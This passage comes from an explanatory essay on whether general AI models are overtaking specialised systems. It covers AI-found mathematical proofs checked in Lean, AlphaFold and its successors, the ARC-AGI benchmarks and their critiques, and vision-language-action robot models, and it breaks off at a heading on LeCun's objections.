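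On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the argument filled more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published it as Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. The code was 17 million lines long. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains that Lean's community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks. Within a week there was a version of 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein describes checking both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

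AlphaProof used Lean to find proofs, but by 2026 general models could find an argument in ordinary language and translate it into Lean themselves. Purpose-built solvers had lost their lead, though Lean had become more important as a proof checker. In August, Claude converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, "working largely autonomously", according to Anthropic. Mathematicians had begun a community effort to do this in 2024 and expected it to take years.

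### What people, Lean and special training contributed

People's contributions varied widely. In August, Anthropic staff asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and told it to believe in itself after a first failure. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), it worked for a day and a half, coordinating about 60 copies of itself and writing 31 million tokens. It didn't prove the hypothesis then, but it improved a related bound on the zeta function. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one. Alpöge was much more involved in the November proof. He guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

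The contribution of earlier human work can be hard to measure. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that they can. Its agents took 88 hours to produce the proof, and the Lean version took another 17. But Willison (2026) recounts in a post with the same title that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on the problem for almost a year, using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had made a breakthrough in August. OpenAI says it began after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and even a rumour helps a laboratory decide which problem is worth the compute. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on his Codex sessions and says he got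 no answer, though OpenAI told him that the model had not looked up user data.

Lean makes this dispute irrelevant to whether the proof is correct. It also catches errors that human readers miss. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts within a day because of one sign error, which had spoiled an argument in one paper and a construction that two others used. A complete Lean proof can't contain such an error. When Leech and colleagues wrote, about 42 per cent of the results had a complete Lean proof, and 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which is normal in research mathematics.

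But Lean checks only the statement it is given. In its standard library, dividing by zero gives zero, so a careless translation of a conjecture can be true only because of that convention. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. This is easy for the 7/8 result, whose statement takes nine lines and uses the library's own definition of the zeta function. It is harder for a conjecture that depends on pages of new definitions.

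The contribution of mathematics-specific training is the least clear. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* dates the start of the internal model's training to 28 August, only days before its agents began work on Navier–Stokes. By 21 September the model had solved more than 100 open problems. This speed suggests OpenAI was building on a model that had already learned a great deal, but doesn't show how much of the new training was mathematical. The results are therefore strong evidence that one model can do research across most of mathematics, and weaker evidence that its ability transferred from other subjects.

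### A record that still depends on an older technique

Claude also broke a record for *elliptic curves*, which are equations such as $y^2 = x^3 - 2$. Mathematicians look for solutions in which $x$ and $y$ are both whole numbers or fractions. One is (3, 5), because $25 = 27 - 2$. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at (1.29, 0.383), which is another solution, and repeating similar steps gives infinitely many. The *rank* of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to generate its infinite supply of solutions, and this curve has rank 1.

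Curves of high rank are extremely rare, and nobody knows whether there is a largest possible rank. Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* reports that Claude found curves of rank at least 30 and 31, and that the previous advance had taken people 18 years. In October, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li regained the record with a curve of rank at least 32. *Rank ≥ 32* (Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li, 2026) lists 32 independent points, so anyone with a computer can check the claim. Showing that the rank is exactly 32 still depends on unproved conjectures (theHigherGeometer, 2026).

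In November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, treated this race as an example of AI's current limits. The AI-assisted searches used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. It starts from a family of curves that all have many independent points, then uses quick calculations to pick out members likely to have more. AI made the search faster, but the main idea was 20 years old. The records also leave open whether ranks have a limit, which a longer list of examples can't settle.

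### What was specific in AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of *amino acids*, small molecules of 20 standard kinds, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, so biologists had tried for decades to predict it from the amino acid sequence.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) describes how DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 does this. First, the system collects the sequences of related proteins from many species and lines them up. For example, amino acid 12 might usually have a positive charge and amino acid 87 a negative one, with both charges reversed in some species. The two probably touch in the folded protein, because reversing only one charge would have made them repel each other. Thousands of such clues indicate which parts of the chain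 lie close together. AlphaFold 2 can also use the known structures of similar proteins as templates.

AlphaFold 2's designers then built geometry into the network. If amino acid A is 5 *ångströms* (ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can be at most 10 apart. The network repeatedly updates its estimate for each pair using the triangles the pair forms with other amino acids. The last part of the network treats each amino acid as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation. Rotating the whole protein doesn't change the predicted shape, so the network needn't learn the same shape from every angle.

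The rest of the system used general methods. The network relies on *attention*, the central operation in transformers, in which each element of the input takes information from the others, weighted by their estimated relevance. The researchers used gradient descent to train all the parts together on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that then held about 170,000 structures. In one training exercise, taken directly from language modelling, they hid some of the amino acids in the aligned sequences and the network had to fill them in.

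In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14, a blind contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. The main score averages the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best system.

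When Jumper and colleagues removed parts of AlphaFold 2's design one at a time, they found that many of them contributed to its accuracy. AlphaFold 2 used a general learning algorithm, but biologists' knowledge was essential to its design, so it fits "The Bitter Lesson" less well than AlphaGo Zero does.

### Less biology in its successors

Later systems have needed fewer of AlphaFold 2's special parts, much as MuZero needed less human help than AlphaGo. ESMFold, from Meta, replaced the aligned sequences with a language model for proteins. Lin, Akin and colleagues trained this model to restore hidden amino acids in millions of separate sequences (*Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model*, 2023). Its weights therefore already contained patterns that AlphaFold 2 looks up in related proteins. ESMFold was much faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurate.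 On the CASP14 proteins it averaged 0.68 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, against about 0.85 for AlphaFold 2.

AlphaFold 3 (2024) does less processing of aligned sequences and no longer treats amino acids as rigid pieces. It starts with atoms in random positions and gradually moves them into place, using a technique better known from image generators. Dropping the specialised assumption about amino acids made the system general enough to also handle DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules, which aren't made of amino acids.

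*SimpleFold: Folding Proteins is Simpler than You Think*, by Wang, Lu and colleagues at Apple (2025), goes further. It uses ordinary transformer layers, with no aligned sequences and no triangle updates, and comes close to the best specialised systems on one standard test. This is good evidence of method generality, but most of the roughly nine million structures in SimpleFold's training data were predictions by earlier systems such as AlphaFold 2, and it also takes input from Meta's protein language model. SimpleFold could do without the specialised design partly because it was trained on predictions from systems that had it.

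None of these systems can write an essay or prove a theorem. They show that general network designs work for proteins, but they don't show that a general model learns protein folding from training on other data.

### General models that run specialised ones

A general model can use a specialised system without matching it at its own task. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), Swanson, Wu and colleagues had several copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o act as scientists with different expertise and design *nanobodies*, small antibody-like proteins, that would attach to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The agents decided to modify four existing nanobodies and chose the tools. Meta's protein language model suggested mutations, a version of AlphaFold predicted how each modified nanobody would attach to the virus, and an older program called Rosetta estimated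 how tightly it would hold. The researchers made and tested 92 designs, two of which bound better to recent variants.

GPT-4o supplied the plan, and the specialised models supplied predictions that GPT-4o probably couldn't have made from its own weights. Biomni, a biomedical agent from Stanford, divides the work in the same way on a larger scale, with about 150 specialised tools. These combined systems can do a wide range of work, but they still rely on a network trained on protein folding to predict how proteins fold.

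General models can also contribute where the hard part is choosing what to test. Genewein and colleagues' 2026 list of AI achievements includes a Google system whose agents propose new uses for existing drugs and compare the proposals in a tournament. Language models are well suited to this task because the relevant evidence is scattered across thousands of papers. The tournament only ranks the proposals, so people still have to test the best ones in a laboratory.

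### When the general model overtakes

Automatic checking alone doesn't explain why mathematics and protein structure turned out differently, because it is possible in both fields. A computer can check a proof, and it can also measure how far a predicted protein structure is from a known one, which is how AlphaFold 2 was trained. Good automatic scores help both general and purpose-built systems.

General models have a bigger advantage when the relevant knowledge is in text and each problem needs a different combination of it. Most known mathematics is written down, and a method from a distant field may solve an open problem. The paper with the 7/8 result, for example, describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In protein structure prediction, the question is the same for millions of sequences, and the best clues are in databases of sequences and atomic positions,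 not in prose. A dedicated network can use all its capacity on that question. Goldfeder and colleagues' argument for specialists applies better to protein structure than to mathematics.

In mathematics, as in games, a model can test its ideas without waiting for an experiment. But in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no immediate practical use for the October results, although he expects some once mathematicians understand the ideas.

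AlphaFold is some evidence against the plan to solve intelligence first. It reached near-experimental accuracy two years before ChatGPT, and by 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for about 200 million proteins. Biologists would have lost years of work if they had waited for a general model. In 2024 Hassabis and John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this specialised system.

Still, AlphaFold benefited a lot from the search for general intelligence. Its attention mechanism came from research on translation, and DeepMind had gathered the researchers and compute for its larger goal. The choice between the two approaches would also matter less if a general model could design and train specialised networks, because building that model first could lead to many systems like AlphaFold. It would still need data like the structures biologists have been adding to the Protein Data Bank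 since 1971, and most diseases have no comparable archive of correct answers.

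## ARC-AGI: puzzles built to be unfamiliar

To solve problems that have no archive of correct answers, a system must be able to learn from very little evidence. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A laboratory can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by supplying enough training data or building in enough knowledge, so a high score obtained that way is weak evidence of how well the system would learn anything else.

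For a single task, the core of Chollet's measure is roughly

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

*Generalisation difficulty* is how far the task goes beyond what the learner has already met. *Priors* are the relevant knowledge it starts with, and *experience* is the information it gains from practice. Chollet defines all three by the length of computer programs, as in Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose two learners become equally good at a task of difficulty 10, and both start with 1 unit of priors. The one that needs 1 unit of experience scores 5, and the one that needs 99 scores 0.1. The full measure averages such scores over many tasks. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to this efficiency, but accepts that efficiency is one sign of it.

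The no-free-lunch theorem implies that every learner needs some inductive bias, so Chollet tried to make a test in which all test-takers could start with the same one. His puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, rely only on *core knowledge*, such as basic ideas about objects, shapes and numbers, and require no language or facts about the world.

### A puzzle and its solution

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each an input and its output, followed by a new input. The solver has to find the rule and produce the new output exactly.

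In one typical puzzle, the inputs contain green lines on a black background. The outputs contain the same lines, but some black cells have turned yellow. All the yellow cells lie inside closed loops, so the rule may be to fill enclosed areas. Turning every black cell next to a green one yellow wouldn't match the examples, because the cells along the outside of the lines stay black. A loop with a gap also stays black inside, which fits the rule about enclosed areas. In another example, four green cells touch only at their corners, and the cell between them turns yellow, so a loop can be closed diagonally. The solver can now fill in the new grid.

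A programmer could write the same rule as a short procedure: start at the edge of the grid, spread up, down and sideways through the black cells, then colour yellow any black cell that the spread didn't reach. People need only a few examples because they already know what it means for one thing to be inside another.

### The three versions

ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, runs the test and has released two harder versions. The human times below come from its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and most of the latest scores come from the ARC Prize results page.

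| | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find a rule from examples | Find several interacting rules | Work out a game's rules and goal by playing |
| Time people take | 30 seconds on average | 5 minutes on average | 7.4 minutes for a median attempt |
| Early AI score | About 20% (2020 competition winner) | 3% (o3, 2025) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) |
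| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% or 100%, depending on the set-up |

For five years, ever larger language models scored poorly on ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had trained it on three quarters of the public practice puzzles. ARC Prize estimated that the higher score cost about $4,500 a puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 per cent for less than $12 a puzzle.

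ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but made the rules more complicated. For example, a shape may act as a symbol that determines what happens to other shapes. The version of o3 that OpenAI eventually released scored only 3 per cent on it (*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*).

The 100 per cent score often attributed to people is a group result. For ARC-AGI-2, about nine or ten people tried each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two solved it within two attempts. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a separate study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 76 per cent on the original training puzzles and 64 per cent on the harder public evaluation set.

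ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The score for each level is $(h/a)^2$, where $a$ is the number of actions the player took and $h$ is a human baseline, with a limit on the credit for beating the baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model scores 1 per cent.

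Scores rose very quickly, from 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol in early July 2026 to 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5 later that month. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and manages its memory, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads on the standard harness with 81.2 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

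Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, so a person cost at most about $21 a game. On the standard harness, Astra's medium effort setting cost nearly twice as much as its maximum setting and scored much lower, because it used more actions.

### General methods and special preparation

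Longer reasoning produced the first high scores by a general model. The model writes down a possible rule, compares it with the examples and tries another if the rule doesn't fit. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra described unfamiliar games as short lists of logical rules and made up its own shorthand for tracking play. This kind of reasoning also helps with mathematics and programming, which suggests that the method is general.

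But models may also have practised on similar puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched the grid numbers to ARC's colours, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. *ARC-AGI-3* infers that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. It also describes how a laboratory could go much further, by having a model generate new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. A model trained on millions of such puzzles would find little in the test unfamiliar.

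*Program search* looks for a program that turns every example input into its output. The 2020 winner tried combinations of operations that people had written for these puzzles, so its score mostly reflected their preparation. Language models can write the programs themselves. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system from the start-up Poetiq in which GPT-5.2 writes code for each puzzle, runs it and fixes the errors. Poetiq conceded its solver was specific to ARC, but said the system behind it was meant for general use. Programmers work the same way on all kinds of problems, so the method is fairly general. However, it needs a way to test the code, and ARC's example pairs provide an automatic check that many real problems lack.

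In *test-time training*, a system adjusts its weights for each new puzzle before answering. It can hide the output of one example, learn to predict it from the others, and repeat this with rotated and recoloured copies of the puzzle. According to ARC Prize (2024), the technique was the main advance in the 2024 competition, during which the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent. Of all these methods, it comes closest to what Chollet wanted to measure, because the system learns something new from a few examples. However, using rotated copies relies on the designers' knowledge that a puzzle still makes sense when every grid is rotated.

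The best competition entries combine several methods. A team from Nvidia won in 2025 with 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, at 20 cents a puzzle, using test-time training and a large set of artificial puzzles. In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another 2026 entry, which scored 87.2 per cent on the public leaderboard with an openly available language model, four modest graphics chips and no internet access. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices. That counts somewhat against the idea that one simple algorithm produced the result, although the entry still depended on a general language model.

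### Small networks trained on puzzles

Some networks have done well without training on any internet text. In *Less is More*, which won ARC Prize's top paper award for 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a network with 7 million weights to revise its answer repeatedly. The network scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde got similar results from a small transformer trained from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card. The transformer learned from about a thousand puzzles, including the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles but not their test answers. By late 2026, a model with 76 million weights had reached 35.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard.

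*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program that searches for short rules that compress the examples, using hand-written detectors for core knowledge to guide the search. It uses no neural networks. It solved 13.3 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each.

The small transformers are evidence of method generality, since ordinary gradient descent can learn abstract rules from a modest collection of puzzles. They also show that a system can score moderately well without being general in any other sense. Vakde's network uses data very efficiently by Chollet's standard, but it can only do grid puzzles, and Chollet's measure is meant to cover a wide range of tasks.

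### Objections to the test

People see a grid as shapes, whereas a language model usually receives it as rows of numbers. This may make the puzzles harder for models for reasons unrelated to reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* reports an experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 that addresses this concern. On a variant of one game, the model scored 0 per cent alone and 97.1 per cent with a harness from Duke University. It received the grid in the same format both times, so the format didn't make the game impossible. But the Duke harness lets a model examine its history of grids with code, which may partly make up for difficulty perceiving the grid. On another game, the model scored 0 per cent with or without the harness.

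OpenAI had a different complaint about GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two settings that kept this reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that a common set-up without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair. That is reasonable for ranking models, but a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. The settings give the model no advice about the games, so scores with them are a better guide to what it can do.

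A harness can also contain a strategy. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. The researchers therefore supplied part of the method for learning a game, and they tested the harness only on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

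The human baseline has also been criticised. *momom2's shortform* calls the comparison between people and AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the measure to get a striking result. ARC Prize included a game if at least two of ten testers finished it, and set the baseline for each level using only people who completed that level. Someone who finishes a level with 1.5 times as many actions as the baseline scores 44 per cent. A typical person would therefore score well below 100 per cent, though surely far above the best model's 0.5 per cent in March.

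ARC Prize also replaces each version with a harder one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. ARC Prize says it is deliberately measuring whatever gap remains between AI and people, and it plans to release ARC-AGI-4, about inventing new ideas, in early 2027. New versions make sense once laboratories can train on the old ones, but tests always designed around what AI does worst will keep showing a gap and are weak evidence of how large it is overall. The time to a high score has also shrunk, from five years for ARC-AGI-1 to about 15 months for ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months for ARC-AGI-3.

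### How much practice people and models need

Older comparisons strongly favoured people on efficiency. Mnih and colleagues gave DQN about 38 days of play on each Atari game, more than 400 times the roughly two hours of practice the professional tester had. In a 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, the time limits allowed a program up to 96,000 steps on a single game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). In one of the preview games, a person needs fewer than five actions for the first level and about 50 for the sixth. The two best entries relied largely on searching through possible actions.

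GPT-6 Astra closed this gap, using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. The best models now learn a new game of this kind at least as efficiently as people do.

The comparison is very different if it includes everything a model learned beforehand. Someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day encounters about 146 million by the age of 20. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has processed roughly 50,000 times as many words. Chollet's ratio therefore depends heavily on how much of that text counts as relevant to a puzzle game. People also have years of experience seeing and moving, as well as whatever evolution gave them, and nobody knows how to convert either into tokens. Sutskever's view that people generalise far better is still consistent with the total amount of text, but no longer with the number of moves needed to learn an ARC game.

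### Scores as evidence of transfer

A high score on hidden puzzles shows that a system can solve new puzzles of a familiar kind, much as DeepMind's XLand agents could play new games from a familiar generator. It shows transfer from other subjects only if the system hasn't trained on similar puzzles, and outsiders can't check this for the leading models. ARC-AGI-3 provides better evidence than the earlier versions because its private games are designed to differ from the public ones. But ARC Prize published 25 games in March, and laboratories had more than five months to build similar ones before Astra's result.

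In April, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that models reason well only in domains that their training covers and where exact feedback is available. Astra's score either counts against that argument or means that OpenAI's training covered puzzle games. To find out which, a laboratory would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with such games and one without, and test both on the private set.

Low scores are just as easy to misread. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, although OpenAI says it had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about networks of points and lines. Its score tripled once it could remember its own reasoning, so the low figure was partly due to a lack of memory. o3's drop from 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 to 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 is harder to explain away. The preview that earned the first score was not identical to the released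 model that earned the second, but both sets of puzzles used the same format and basic ideas, so whatever o3 had learned from the first set carried over poorly to the second.

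## Robots: whether the method works in the physical world

A robot in a kitchen has to act while things move around it, and it can break a glass if it makes a mistake. A model playing an ARC game has neither problem, because the game pauses while the model thinks and a failed attempt uses only compute. LeCun's case against scaling language models rests largely on this difference, so robots are a good test of whether the laboratories' learning method works away from a screen.

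### Words, images and movements as tokens

A transformer can process anything engineers can turn into a sequence of tokens. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind did this for Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion weights.

| Input or output | How it becomes tokens |
|---|---|
| Text | Each piece of a word gets a number from 0 to 31,999 |
| Button presses | Each button gets a number from 0 to 1,023 |
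| Joint positions and motor forces | Software scales each value to between −1 and 1, then rounds it to one of 1,024 steps, numbered from 32,000 |
| Images | A small network turns each square of 16 by 16 pixels into a list of numbers |

For example, a motor force of 0.5 on the scaled range is three quarters of the way from −1 to 1, which is step 768, so it becomes token 32,768. To move a robot arm, Gato reads the tokens for the camera image and the joints and predicts the next few action tokens, which the software converts back into forces or speeds.

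Gato learned to predict the next token, much like a language model, but only text and actions counted towards the loss. Most of its data came from recordings of specialised agents, each trained on its own task by reinforcement learning. With one set of weights, Gato could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Reed and colleagues tested it on 604 control tasks, using a scale on which random behaviour scored 0 and the specialist agent scored 100. Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of them.

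That is broad model generality, but the breadth reduced Gato's performance on Atari. Gato reached the average human score in 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44. Gato's tasks evidently competed for weights or training time, as one would expect from Goldfeder and colleagues' argument for specialists.

To test whether the tasks also helped each other, the researchers removed four tasks from the training data and later gave a smaller version of Gato a few demonstrations of each. In two simulated control tasks, pretraining on all the remaining data helped most, while pretraining on only text and images either didn't help or hurt. In a maze-like 3D world, text and images helped, perhaps because the scenes look fairly natural. In the Atari game *Boxing*, a network with random weights seemed to learn better than any pretrained one.

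Transfer was much stronger between similar tasks. Gato's training had included stacking red blocks on blue ones. It then trained on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took under three hours to record, and on some simulated ones. After this it succeeded 60 per cent of the time on the real robot. A network that learned from the new demonstrations alone succeeded once in 200 attempts.

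### From one robot body to another

Data from one robot is hard to reuse on another, because the joint angles that lift a cup with one arm may knock it over with a different arm. DeepMind's *RoboCat* (2023) reported that one network trained on 250 tasks, with several kinds of arm, could outperform networks trained on single tasks while being only three to six times larger. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) pooled over a million recorded movements from 22 kinds of robot, with the help of 21 institutions.

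Newer systems, called *vision-language-action models*, usually start from a network that has already learned from images and text. Many replace Gato's action tokens with *flow matching*, which produces a short stretch of smooth movement at once. During training, researchers mix a recorded movement with random noise, and the network learns the direction from the noise to the movement. Suppose the right movement is 6 centimetres to the right and the random starting value is −2. The network should output the difference, 8. When controlling the robot, the network covers that distance in a few steps, for example from −2 to 0, 2, 4 and then 6.

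The company Physical Intelligence built its model π0.7 this way, with about 5 billion weights. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, this single network matched the company's specialised models at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. It therefore avoided much of the performance loss that Gato's breadth caused. It had learned partly from recordings of those specialised models, just as Gato had learned partly from recordings of other specialists.

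The best evidence of transfer comes from folding shirts. The company had collected its folding data mostly on small, light arms, and none on a pair of larger industrial arms called UR5e. π0.7 still folded shirts successfully on the UR5e 80 per cent of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, controlling the UR5e remotely, succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time in their first attempts at the task. Operators of the small robot tilt the gripper to pin the cloth to the table, but on the UR5e π0.7 grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits the longer arms better.

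If people can fold shirts using the same cameras and grippers as the model, this comparison also helps to rule out hardware as the reason robots lag.

π0.7 could also follow instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training. For longer unfamiliar jobs, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a person first had to talk it through the steps. Ai and colleagues say that success rates often exceed 90 per cent on familiar tasks and fall to between 60 and 80 per cent on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot. They admit that in such a large dataset they can't be sure which tasks are really new. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks much more than removing a random fifth, which supports Amodei's emphasis on breadth.

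### Scaling robot data and models

No downloadable dataset of movement is comparable to a trillion words of text, so robot companies have to record their own. Xiaomi gave people handheld grippers with cameras and recorded more than 100,000 hours of them handling objects in homes, shops, factories and offices. Data can be collected faster this way than by operating robots remotely. Xiaomi first trained a model on these recordings. A second stage of training, on about 10,000 hours of data mostly from real robots, taught the model to control robot arms and follow ordinary commands.

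*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes an experiment on how much the first stage matters. Xiaomi's researchers trained copies of a 5-billion-weight model on different amounts of this data, then gave them all the same second stage. They tested the models on four chores, such as packing a bag, in rooms and with objects that were new to the models.

| First-stage data | Success in unseen rooms |
|---|---|
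| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

Larger models also did better. The smallest of the three scored 61 per cent and the largest, about four times its size, scored 79 per cent. The models had already trained on these chores in the second stage, so the figures measure transfer to new rooms, not to new skills. On a simulated kitchen benchmark, the finished model succeeded at 80 per cent of simple tasks but 32 per cent of unfamiliar combinations of them, where the previous best was 15 per cent.

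*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) also reports favourable scaling, with about 20,000 hours of data from nine kinds of robot. These trends are encouraging, but they rest on far fewer measurements than the scaling laws for language models.

General pretraining can replace some of the robot data. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attached the same kind of movement network to vision-language models of different sizes. They kept the vision-language models' weights fixed, so only the movement network learned from robot data. On one set of simulated tasks, the system built on a model with 552 billion weights succeeded 87.8 per cent of the time after 10 demonstrations per task, while the one built on a model with 2 billion weights succeeded 85.6 per cent of the time after 50.

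This looks like strong transfer from text and images to movement, which Gato's tests did not show, but model size may not be the only reason for it. When the researchers altered the objects and scenes, the largest model succeeded 45 per cent of the time, but the two models with 32 billion weights (23 and 30 per cent) did about as well as the two with 2 billion (23 and 29 per cent). The largest model also came from a different developer and received more than twice as many tokens for each observation.

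### A language model in direct control

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and several groups connected it directly to robots. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who included members of the RoboDojo team, tested it on that benchmark's 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Astra used camera images to choose where each hand should go next, and ordinary software calculated the joint movements. Astra had not been trained on these tasks, yet it ranked above all 40 robot models on the public leaderboard. The table compares its success rates with those of DM0.5, the best of the 40.

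| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Changed objects and layouts | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Remembering earlier events | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences of steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precise movements | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra arranged numbered objects to make the largest number in 60 per cent of attempts, while no robot model succeeded in even 5 per cent. But it never inserted tubes into a rack, and it built a tower in only 2 per cent of attempts, partly because it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because its prompt described each task and how the benchmark scores it, which the robot models weren't given. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time with the same set-up. Outsiders can't tell whether Astra's improvement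 came from general ability or from training on something close to robot control.

Galbot's own tests, in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), show the same division. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials of mostly simple picking and placing with one arm, compared with 18 for π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model. With humanlike hands, Astra scored 16.6 out of 100, compared with 44.2 for a version of π0.5 trained on the tasks. The score rose to 61.6 when π0.5 proposed the movements and Astra corrected about an eighth of them. A pilot test in *VICTR* (2026) likewise found that Astra was good at planning and limited mainly by physical execution.

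Astra is also far too slow for many tasks. In Galbot's walking test, 30 seconds of movement took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total, and the simulation had to pause during each call. None of the five attempts reached the goal. Yu and colleagues' system avoids this delay by using a large model's internal representations without generating text, and it produces each stretch of movement in about a fifth of a second.

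### LeCun's objections

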